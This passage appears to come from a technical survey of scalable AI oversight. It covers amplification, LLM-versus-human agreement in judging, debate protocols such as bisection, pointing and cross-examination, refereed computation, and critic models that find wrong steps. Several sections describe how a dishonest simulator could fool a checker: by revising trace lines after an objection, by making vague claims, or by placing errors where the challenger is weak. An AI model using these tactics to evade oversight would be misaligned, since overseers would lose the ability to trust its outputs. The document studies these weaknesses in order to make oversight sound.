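Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the term "amplified oversight" for the broader aim of getting feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. This hypothetical person is close to the judge in these protocols. The plan proposes reducing hard questions to ones that people can supervise, though it is still a hypothesis that people can supervise them.

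Researchers have paid more attention to splitting tasks, mostly to make models more capable. *D-CORE* (2026) trains a model to use software tools. The model splits a task into subtasks, works through each one and joins the results into a complete solution, which it is then trained on. This resembles the amplification loop with the model in H's place, and it needs no stronger model as a teacher. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write subquestions, without solutions, that guide another model while it learns to reason.

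These methods leave out the human judgment that a simulated judge needs to predict. In amplification, the way a person splits questions and weighs the answers defines what counts as a good answer. When a model does the splitting alone, training can make it better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting what a careful person would approve. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* adds that models sometimes skip a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one. Direct tests of amplification as a form of oversight are still rare. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists amplification among the main proposals, but the earlier experiments it cites are all on debate.

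### How closely models match human reviewers

The question on line 295 of the review is whether a trial has a clear methodological flaw. Medical researchers answer a very similar question when they assess a trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. Their standard tool, RoB 2, covers five areas and gives an overall rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

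Studies of such ratings usually report kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of 100 trials. If each picked their 20 at random, they would still agree on about 68 trials. If they actually agree on 80, κ is (80 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.38. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three people rate 50 trials from published reviews, then gave the same trials to OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025. The table compares each set of ratings with the panel's, using a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses.

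| Area | o3 and the panel | Original reviewers and the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Choice of results to report | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Overall rating | 0.23 | 0.36 |

In three of the five areas, o3 was closer to the panel than the original reviewers were, although with only 50 trials these differences are uncertain. On departures from the intended treatment, o3 did little better than chance. Its overall rating matched the panel's in 46% of trials, compared with 54% for the original reviewers. It was also stricter, rating 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers.

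Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, found even less agreement. They compared four models from the same period with published RoB 2 ratings of 100 trials, and κ for the overall rating was between 0.06 and 0.13. The models were again too strict. When a second researcher repeated the assessments in a new session, a model's new ratings agreed only moderately with its earlier ones, with κ between 0.34 and 0.52.

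Human reviewers don't do much better with this tool. Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual κ for trained reviewers at 0.15 to 0.20, and Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a study of experienced reviewers that found 0.16. A simulator cannot reliably predict a verdict when experts disagree about it this much. Whoever writes the procedure can help by asking narrower questions. With the older RoB 1 tool, the same four models reached a κ of 0.27 to 0.39.

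All these models are long out of date, but newer ones don't always match people better. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines three sets of human ratings from software engineering, such as ratings of how well a short note explains a change to a program. The best models in the original studies, including GPT-4, agreed with the raters less than a typical human rater did. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better.

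Models do much better when the criteria are clear. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used models to grade proposed scientific laws on criteria such as validity. The models' agreement with five experts (κ of 0.77 to 0.84) was within the range of the experts' agreement with one another.

### Agreement with whom

Agreement between the simulator and the challenger is weak evidence that their predictions are right, because two models can agree with each other and still be wrong about people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people rate legal reasoning about human-rights cases. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, the models agreed with each other far more (0.41 on a scale similar to κ) than the people did (0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). If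 a simulator and a challenger shared a pattern like this, the challenger would accept lines that a person would reject.

"Human judgement" can also mean different things depending on who is judging. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that both three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. The scores of one open-weight model correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the others, so they weren't answering carelessly. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did, and a model 64 times larger than the smallest one tested came no closer to the crowdworkers' ratings. The cause is unclear, but one possible factor is that the experts had seen each other's scores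 before their second round of rating and the crowdworkers had not.

A simulator trained on one group's answers may therefore lose to a checker from another group, so the judge's procedure needs to specify whose judgement each query requires. For line 295, "a trial statistician" is a much better specification than "a person".

Averages can also hide poor predictions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of how AI systems behave. On single responses, the correlation was between 0.14 and 0.60, depending on the trait. Averaging many responses from each system raised it substantially. Averages are enough for ranking systems, but the challenger can dispute any individual line of a trace.

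### Verdicts that change inside a longer list

Gandhi and colleagues gave o3 each trial in a fresh conversation. By study 37, a simulator that writes the whole review would have hundreds of earlier lines and a full list of criteria in its context, which can change its answer.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues measured a closely related effect in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026). Six grading models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether each of 500 conversations between a user and an AI system broke a rule. The study used 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. In one condition the grading model saw a single rule, and in the other it saw all 57 and gave a verdict on each before giving an overall verdict.

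In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI system said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57 rules. In another case on the Liao and colleagues project page, an AI system urged a slightly drunk user to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged that this encouraged illegal behaviour when it was given only the relevant rule, but classified it as safe behaviour when it was given the full list.

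Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on matters of style, such as being concise, but all six models also became more lenient about a rule against pursuing unassigned goals. When the models judged all the rules in one response, their overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones, so the change was in how they read the individual rules.

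Liao and colleagues also report an inconsistency rate, the share of conversations in which the verdict on the whole list differs from the verdict implied by judging each rule separately. One violation is enough to break the whole list. The rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase would occur even if the longer list had no effect on how a model judged each rule. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, and these errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. The shifts on individual rules are better evidence of such an effect, because they don't depend on combining many checks.

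The study compared the models with themselves and included no human verdicts, so its results don't show which of the two readings is closer to a person's. However, the challenge protocol determines which reading counts, because the checker sees the disputed line with only its relevant coordinates. The simulator therefore has to predict the answer a person would give to that query alone. A simulator that became lenient in a long trace would write "no clear flaw" on lines where the checker, looking at one study, would find a flaw.

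Liao and colleagues tried three remedies. Compared with a plain request, instructing the models to go through every rule before reaching an overall verdict reduced inconsistency in three models but increased it in two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. The researchers rewarded Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, when its verdict on the whole list matched its separate verdicts on each rule, and its inconsistency rate on new conversations fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules changed, so the training had mostly corrected the overall verdicts.

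The third remedy was to rewrite the rules. An automated process searched for conversations that the rules left unclear and revised the rules to settle them. The two best revisions stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. With these revisions, 18% and 21% of conversations became consistent, and 4% became inconsistent. For a literature review, this suggests that the criterion for line 295 should itself state how it relates to the other criteria, so that the simulator doesn't have to infer this from the rest of the trace.

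### Measuring the mismatch

To measure how well a simulator predicts the judge, a developer can first choose the group whose judgement counts and write down the instructions they will follow. The developer can then draw lines at random from finished traces. The sample has to include lines the challenger accepted, since errors that both models share will appear only there.

Several people then answer each sampled query independently, with only the material the checker would have. Using at least four people, as He and colleagues recommend, lets the developer compare each person's answers with a reasonably stable summary of the others'. The simulator answers the same queries, with each query presented both within the full trace and on its own, and does this a few times. Liao and colleagues used five repetitions.

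| Comparison | What a gap indicates |
|---|---|
| Each person with the other people | The query has no settled answer |
| The simulator, answering alone, with the people | It mispredicts the judge |
| The simulator within the trace and alone | The surrounding lines change its answer |
| The simulator with its own repeated answers | Its predictions are unstable |

The first comparison sets the standard for the second. Suppose each reviewer matches the majority of the other reviewers on 80 of 100 studies, and the simulator matches the majority on 74. The simulator's shortfall is 6 points rather than 26, because a typical reviewer also differs from the majority on 20. Recording the direction of the errors is also useful, because the review will include too many bad studies if most of the simulator's 26 errors are flaws it failed to report.

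It also helps to separate queries people largely agree on from those they don't, but He and colleagues show that this can mislead, because models can appear to outperform people on the disputed items. One reason is that researchers often compare the model with the median of all the human ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, while comparing people with each other one at a time. Another is that choosing items because certain people disagreed about them makes those same people look unreliable. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place on disputed summaries of computer code, the rater showed the same apparent advantage.

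Two statistical tests can help decide whether the simulator is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the rest. It allows the model a small margin because models are cheaper, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of the people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) covers cases where different people answered different questions. It repeatedly forms small panels, replaces one member with the model, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set amount. About 100 items are often enough.

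Both tests measure whether a model could replace one member of a group. A simulator replaces the whole group on every line, so a systematic error that a panel of five would dilute affects the entire trace.

When a procedure depends on one particular expert, the developer needs to compare the simulator with that individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used models to imitate individual survey participants across 19 studies and scored the imitations in several ways. One measure is how close each answer comes to the real person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the score is 0.833. Another is whether the model tends to give higher answers for people who gave higher answers themselves. This second measure is needed because a model that always answered 4 could score well on closeness when most people answer near the middle, without having learned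 anything about any individual.

Results should be reported separately for each kind of line. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, an average over the five areas would have hidden the one in which o3 barely exceeded chance. A simulator defending a false answer could put its error in a kind of line where it predicts the judge poorly, and a challenger trained from the same model is likely to do the same.

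## Two ways to find the disputed step

Suppose again that the simulator has wrongly written "no clear flaw" on line 295 of the caffeine review, and that the error has changed the review's answer. A challenger that has noticed the error has to direct the checker to line 295 so that the checker doesn't have to read the other 1,023 lines. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave two protocols for this. In bisection, the models repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of work until one line remains. In pointing, the method used for the ten-line sum, the simulator writes out the whole trace and the challenger names a line. Both protocols assume that people always give the same answer to the same query. A third protocol in the same paper allows their answers to vary.

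### Bisection

Bisection works with states, where the state after a given line is everything the procedure needs to continue from there. In the ten-line sum, the state is the running total and the position in the list. In the review, it includes the verdicts on all studies screened so far. Complexity theorists call a state a configuration and write *S* for the space it takes up.

The simulator starts by claiming that the procedure ends in a certain state after *T* steps. The protocol then runs as follows:

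1. The simulator gives the state halfway through the disputed stretch.
2. The challenger says which half is wrong.
3. The models repeat steps 1 and 2 on that half, until it contains a single step.
4. The checker confirms that every state the simulator gave has the proper form, and tests whether the remaining step really leads from the state before it to the state after it. If it does, the simulator wins. If not, the challenger wins.

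As printed, the paper's procedure continues with the half that the challenger did not pick. This must be a mistake, because the proof requires the half the challenger picked.

In the review, every state up to line 294 is true, and every state from line 295 onwards is false because it contains the wrong verdict on study 37. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten halvings are enough to find the disputed step.

| Round | Lines in dispute | Simulator gives the state after line | That state is | Challenger picks |
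|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | False | First half |
| 2 | 1–512 | 256 | True | Second half |
| 3 | 257–512 | 384 | False | First half |
| 4 | 257–384 | 320 | False | First half |
| 5 | 257–320 | 288 | True | Second half |
| 6 | 289–320 | 304 | False | First half |
| 7 | 289–304 | 296 | False | First half |
| 8 | 289–296 | 292 | True | Second half |
| 9 | 293–296 | 294 | True | Second half |
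| 10 | 295–296 | 295 | False | First half |

After seven rounds, only the eight lines on study 37 remain, and after ten, only line 295 remains. The checker then makes one query to a person, asking whether the trial has a clear methodological flaw.

Completeness holds because a simulator with the true answer can run the procedure once, keep a record, and give the true state every time. Every half is then correct, so the last step is correct whatever the challenger picks.

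To show soundness, suppose the final state is false. The starting state is true because it is just the question. One half must therefore start true and end false: the first half if the simulator gives a false state for the midpoint, or the second if it gives a true one. The challenger can pick that half each time, until the one remaining step starts true and ends false, which no correct step can do.

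Even if the simulator has no complete trace prepared and makes up each midpoint after learning which half the challenger picked, it will still end up defending a false step.

But the challenger has to choose correctly every time. If it ever picks a half in which every step is correct, the simulator can give accurate states from then on and win. A challenger with an independent 95% chance of getting each of the ten choices right would get them all right only about 60% of the time. An honest challenger avoids wrong choices by running the procedure itself and comparing each midpoint with its own record.

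Theorem 5.1 bounds the time and human input needed for any question that a procedure can decide in *T* steps and space *S*. Both honest models need O(*T* log *T*) time, meaning at most some fixed multiple of *T* log *T*. The checker looks at about log₂ *T* states, so it needs O(*S* log *T*) time. It also makes at most one query to a person. The best method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a single untrusted prover takes time that grows with *S*² rather than *S*, and it can't handle human judgement because it relies on the PCP theorem.

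### Pointing

The pointing protocol has only three steps:

1. The simulator writes out the whole trace.
2. The challenger names one line, along with the earlier entries that the line depends on.
3. The checker reads those entries and tests the line. If the line follows from them, the simulator wins. If not, the challenger wins.

The proof of Theorem 5.3 uses the same argument as the ten-line sum. A trace can end in a false answer only if it contains a faulty line, and the challenger finds that line through its own run of the procedure.

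Counting from 0, line 295 is number 294, which is 0100100110 in ten-bit binary. The challenger's choices in the bisection table give the same ten digits, with 0 for each first half and 1 for each second half. So the challenger supplies the same information in both protocols. It sends one bit at a time in bisection, with a new state from the simulator before each bit, but sends all ten at once in pointing, after the simulator has committed to every line.

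The challenger could cheat by misstating which entries a line depends on. For example, it might list the quotations from study 38 as the inputs to line 295, which would make a correct verdict on study 37 look wrong. The judge's procedure should therefore fix each line's inputs in advance, as the review does, so that the checker can look them up.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that checking the whole procedure could take up to *T* human judgements, while either protocol needs at most one.

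### Why pointing needs cross-examination

In an ordinary debate, the checker reads everything the two models write. Here that would mean reading all 1,024 lines, so pointing to the disputed step would save no reading. The checker therefore reads only a few entries, but a dishonest simulator could then cheat if it can decide what those entries contain after it hears the objection.

Suppose the simulator keeps its trace private and supplies lines on request. Line 291 should quote every passage about the methods of study 37, including a paragraph that reveals the flaw. If the challenger disputes line 295, the simulator leaves that paragraph out of line 291, and line 295's conclusion, "no clear flaw", follows from what remains. If the challenger disputes line 291 instead, the simulator includes the paragraph, and line 291 is correct. Each line passes when disputed, but no single trace contains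 both versions of line 291.

The checker can close this loophole through cross-examination, by asking a separate copy of the simulator, which hasn't seen the objection, what line 291 contains. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the checker and both models may question independent copies of either model, and the checker may read the trace selectively. A developer can easily get independent copies of a language model by running it several times in parallel, or by deleting the earlier debate messages from one model's context before querying it.

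A copy asked for lines 291 and 295 together could still guess from the question that someone has disputed the verdict, so it is safer to ask each copy for a single line. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, its answers then depend only on the line number and together form a fixed trace, even if nobody has written it down. However, an honest copy may have to redo all the work leading up to its line. For a review of 1,024 lines, it is simpler to save the whole trace before the challenger sees it, and then the checker doesn't need copies.

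Cross-examination came out of experiments with people. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had them debate physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters often escaped by being vague. They could make a claim with two meanings, then pick one once they knew which part of their argument the opponent was challenging.

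In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and says that two of the five lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The honest debater asks an earlier copy of the opponent which meaning it intended, and attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

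Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two. One partner leaves the room early and later answers the question using only what the team had written by the relevant point in the debate. The other team wins if it can tell the partner's answer from the debater's. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this rule.

They also worried that in training with cross-examination, each model would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent but would have to agree with its own copies, and the opponent may be a copy too. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners lose unless they make the same move but can't privately agree on one. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. Saving the trace in advance also avoids this problem.

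### Choosing between the two

The table compares the protocols in general and on the review.

| | Bisection | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's time | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*T* log *T*) |
| Challenger's time | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*T* log *T*) |
| Checker's time | O(*S* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*), where *l* is the length of the longest query |
| Checker's queries to a person | At most 1 | At most 1 |
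| What the simulator writes for the review | 10 midpoint states and a final state | 1,024 lines |
| What the challenger writes for the review | 10 one-bit choices | One ten-bit pointer and the line's inputs |
| Cross-examination | Not needed | Needed, unless the simulator saves the trace first |

Both methods take the same amount of human time, because a simple program can compare the states or look up the entries and the person only has to answer the final query. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how much memory the procedure needs.

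Bisection is better for a long calculation that uses little memory. A simulation of a simple physical system might run for a billion steps while keeping track of only a few numbers. Bisection can find the disputed step in thirty rounds, without the simulator having to send a billion-line trace.

Bisection loses its advantage when the state is nearly as long as the trace, because the checker may do as much work as the procedure itself. The review is closer to this case, since the state after line 294 includes the verdicts on 36 earlier studies, the quotations from study 37 and the list of studies still to screen. In the last step of bisection, the checker has to confirm that line 295 changed none of this, including the verdict on study 12. In pointing, an entry never changes once the simulator has written it, so the checker needs only line 295 and its inputs.

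Bisection also requires the simulator to give each state exactly. A summary such as "the better trials mostly favour caffeine" could fit the work on both sides of the midpoint, so the challenger wouldn't know which half to pick. Barnes and colleagues describe the same problem for a computation whose states are too long for the judge to read. The simulator's vague description might match an enormous number of exact states that fit the first half and an enormous number that fit the second, even if no state fits both. Questioning copies about single bits of the state solves this, at least when the players have unlimited computing power.

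### Debates between unlimited players

Bisection can handle extremely long computations. A procedure whose whole state fits in *S* bits has at most 2ˢ different states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would loop forever, so a procedure that finishes takes at most 2ˢ steps. About *S* halvings reduce those steps to one. With a 100-bit state, 100 rounds could settle a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

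This is one way to see why debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory. Irving and colleagues stated in 2018 that for any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

Their proof uses alternating turns instead of halving. Suppose a judge can compare any two holiday destinations. Alice names one, and Bob tries to name a better one. Alice can be sure of winning only if there is a destination *x* such that, for every destination *y*, *x* is at least as good as *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition:

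there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … such that the judge says yes.

Conditions of this form give P with no turns and NP with one. They cover all of PSPACE when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, where checking a solution may take exponential time. Alice can then commit to a trace too long for anyone to read, because the judge only asks her copies about a few bits of it.

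These theorems assume players with unlimited computing power. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an honest Alice would have to give the state after step 2⁹⁹. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### How few bits the checker must read

In a 2018-style debate, the judge may read every message and then do a long calculation to decide who won. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how few bits a checker could read and still decide correctly. They call this number the debate query complexity of a problem. It includes the bits the checker reads from both the question and the debate, but doesn't limit how much the players write.

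Their main idea is to hand the judge's calculation to one of the players. Suppose Alice argues that the answer is no, and a circuit of *m* gates computes the judge's verdict from the debate. The new protocol is then:

1. Alice and Bob hold the original debate.
2. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
3. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own value for the output gate is yes, he can name that gate instead.
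4. The checker reads the name of the gate, its value and the values of its two inputs.

The name takes log *m* bits and the three values take one bit each, so the checker reads at most log *m* + 3 bits. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, that is 10 + 3 = 13 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit, so the limit for a circuit of about a million gates is 23 bits.

Some circuits need even fewer bits if the players walk through the circuit from the output towards the inputs. If an AND gate gives 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, and Alice picks one. If an OR gate gives 1, at least one of its inputs must be 1, and Bob picks one. The walk ends at a single bit of the question, which the checker looks up. The walk takes one more bit than the circuit has levels. A balanced circuit that combines 1,024 input bits has ten levels, so the checker reads 11 bits. For a chain of 1,024 gates, the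 walk would take 1,025 bits, while naming the faulty gate still takes 13.

Applying the idea a second time doesn't reduce the number of bits to read. Describing the decision of a checker that reads *ℓ* bits may take a circuit of up to 2^*ℓ* gates. Naming one of those gates takes *ℓ* bits again, and the three values add more.

The checker must also read at least log *n* bits when every one of the *n* bits in a question can affect the answer. It has to be able to reach all *n* positions, and a checker that uses each bit it reads to decide where to look next can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* positions by reading *ℓ* bits. Choosing positions at random lowers this limit by at most 3 bits. Proving a slightly higher limit would be a major result, because a proof that some problem in NP requires log *n* + 6 bits would also show that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates. The best comparable bound that Brown-Cohen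 and colleagues cite is about 5*n*.

Their central theorem states that the problems a checker can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the procedure use an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the question's length. The protocol above shows that O(log *n*) bits are enough for every problem in the class. For example, if the judge's circuit has *n*³ gates, the checker reads 3 log *n* + 3 bits. In the other direction, a checker that reads so few bits can look in only polynomially many places, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything it might do. Supplying that table as advice turns the protocol back into an ordinary debate.

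Earlier theory reached an even smaller number by counting only the bits read from the debate. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes a 1995 theorem by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor, which shows that for any problem in PSPACE, a checker needs to read only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate. But that checker also reads the question in full, and the players have to encode the debate as in the PCP theorem, whereas the 2026 protocol needs only the gate values themselves.

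The 2026 results assume that both players have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the checker decides. When the checker is a person or another language model, nobody has a circuit for its decisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list players with limited computing power, opaque checkers and human judgement among their open problems. Another is whether debates between real models follow the logarithmic pattern.

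Bits are also a poor measure of a person's effort. The verdict on line 295 is one bit, but the statistician has to read a page of quotations to check it. In the 2023 protocols, the length *l* of the longest query accounts for this reading. The logarithm covers only the work of finding the right page, which a program can do.

### Referees for computer programs

Computer scientists have built working versions of bisection to check calculations done by machines they don't trust. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client who gives the same program to several servers. The client always gets the right result if at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one. If the servers' results differ, the client, or someone acting for the client, becomes the referee.

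The servers use hashes, which are short fingerprints of a program's state. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum require a collision-resistant hash, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two states with the same fingerprint. The referee compares the servers' hashes for the midpoint of the run. If they match, the first disagreement came later; otherwise, it came earlier. The referee keeps halving the range this way, and after about log *T* rounds has one state that the servers agree on and different claims about the next. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), each server then supplies a log of the memory that the disputed step uses, and the referee carries out the step and eliminates every server whose hash doesn't match the result. With more than two servers, the referee repeats the search until the remaining ones agree.

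Hashes remove the main drawback of bisection, because the referee never has to read a whole state. But they also weaken the guarantee, because a server with unlimited computing power could find two states with the same hash, whereas Theorem 5.1 holds even against a simulator with unlimited power. Hashes could also help with pointing. If the simulator published a hash of its trace before the challenger objected, it couldn't feasibly change a line afterwards without the checker noticing.

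Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype, Quin, that worked on ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers. Their paper also gives a one-round protocol for highly parallel calculations, but this protocol translates the calculation into algebra, which rules out human judgement.

The company Gensyn now uses bisection to check machine-learning work. Its *Verde Verification System In Production* describes how two providers run the same job, such as training a model. If their results differ, the system finds the earliest training iteration on which they disagree, then the earliest disputed operation within it. The referee runs only that operation. In a job with 1,024 iterations of 1,024 operations each, ten rounds would find the iteration and ten more would find the operation, out of more than a million. Gensyn uses the system in Judge, its service for evaluations that outsiders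 can verify. Some blockchain systems settle disputes in a similar way, with the blockchain as the referee.

Gensyn chose this approach because a cryptographic proof from a single provider costs orders of magnitude more than the job itself. Paying two providers to do the whole job is still expensive, so the company also describes a cheaper version for training jobs, in which the second provider repeats only a randomly chosen part. The second provider may miss an error outside that part, so this version depends on a penalty for cheating far larger than the payment for the job.

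Two honest providers can also get different results. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may order the same calculation differently. *Verde* (2025), the paper behind the system, therefore introduces a library that fixes the order on all hardware, so honest providers get the same bits.

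Here the referee is a machine that settles the last step by rerunning it. Rerunning it confirms that a provider used the agreed model and data but, as Gensyn acknowledges, not that the model's output is true. The last step in the caffeine review is a question for a statistician, and a software library can't ensure that two statisticians will give the same answer.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) extend refereed protocols to allow the final check to be an expensive measurement. They note that earlier protocols cover only fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the referee can read in full. In their example, a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, but testing a single prediction takes a costly laboratory experiment. Two competing provers supply the results, and the researcher runs an experiment only to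 settle a disagreement.

The provers must also show that they have drawn a fair sample of the cases in which the two models differ. They do this using sums over all 2ᵈ possible *d*-bit inputs, and settle a disputed sum by halving, as in the prime-counting debate. Researchers need to run at most one experiment themselves to choose a model that, with high probability, has an error rate no more than slightly above the better model's. The researchers' work grows only polynomially with *d*, but the provers need exponential time in the general case.

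## How well models find a wrong step

The soundness proofs for bisection and pointing assume an honest challenger that finds an error whenever the simulator's answer is false. A real challenger is a language model and will sometimes miss an error. In the pointing protocol, it must either name one line that doesn't follow from the entries that line depends on or accept the trace.

Suppose again that the caffeine review has only one error, the claim on line 295 that study 37 has no clear methodological flaw. The challenger can win in one way and lose in three.

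| Challenger's response | What the checker finds | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes line 295 | The study has a clear flaw | Challenger |
| Accepts the trace | Nothing, because there is no line to check | Simulator |
| Disputes line 120, which correctly excludes study 15 | The line is correct | Simulator |
| Disputes line 296, which includes study 37 | The line follows from lines 290 to 295 | Simulator |

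On its own, line 296 looks wrong to anyone who knows that the study is flawed, but the simulator applied the rule correctly. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats such cases as the central difficulty in locating errors, since a failure may first become visible several steps after the mistake that caused it.

Most tests set a slightly different task from the protocol's. *ProcessBench* (2024) requires a model to name the earliest wrong step in a solution, or to answer −1 if every step is correct. It uses the earliest step because people can disagree about whether a step that builds on a mistake is itself correct. The protocol settles that question by counting a line as correct if it follows from its inputs. A challenger can also win by naming any faulty line, including a later, separate error that such a test would mark as a wrong answer.

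### What a 10% miss rate costs

Suppose a challenger finds the error in 90 of 100 flawed traces and accepts the other ten, so the dishonest simulator wins those ten. If each attempt missed a tenth of the errors independently, an average of one error would remain undetected after two attempts and 0.1 after three. But if the challenger misses the same ten errors every time, more attempts won't help.

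It is more likely that the challenger always misses some errors and only sometimes misses others. Suppose it can never find 5 of the 100 errors and has a 90 in 95 chance of finding each of the others on each attempt. On average, it would miss 10 errors after one attempt and about 5.3 after two, and more attempts could never bring the number below 5.

A challenger that scored 90% on the test could still lose almost every time. If the five invisible errors are all of one kind, such as missing passages, a simulator rewarded for winning could learn to make only that kind of error.

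Retries also produce more false objections. If the challenger wrongly objects to 5% of correct traces on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over eight attempts it will object at least once to about 34% of correct traces. During training, each false objection uses one checker query. After training, nobody checks the objections, so users would distrust many right answers.

### From step labels to critics

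Step-level supervision began as a way to train better problem solvers. People label each step of a solution, and a process reward model learns from their labels to score the steps of new solutions. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared this method with rewarding only the final answer on mathematics problems. According to Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the 2023 work established that step labels are the stronger training signal.

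*ProcessBench* specifically tests how well models find the wrong step, using 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that process reward models mostly failed to generalise to the harder problems and often did worse than general language models asked to criticise each step.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to criticize code containing mistakes that a model had made naturally. Evaluators preferred these criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid code reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". However, they invented some bugs. Teams of a person and a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.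 The checker in the challenge protocol does similar filtering, because a person who looks at the line should reject an invented error.

### Errors that strong models make on their own

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. A process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. The score is low if a model does badly on either flawed or correct solutions. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. The weak models marked almost every step as correct.

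Scores also depended on how the models were asked. GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 when it had to judge every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models did worse.

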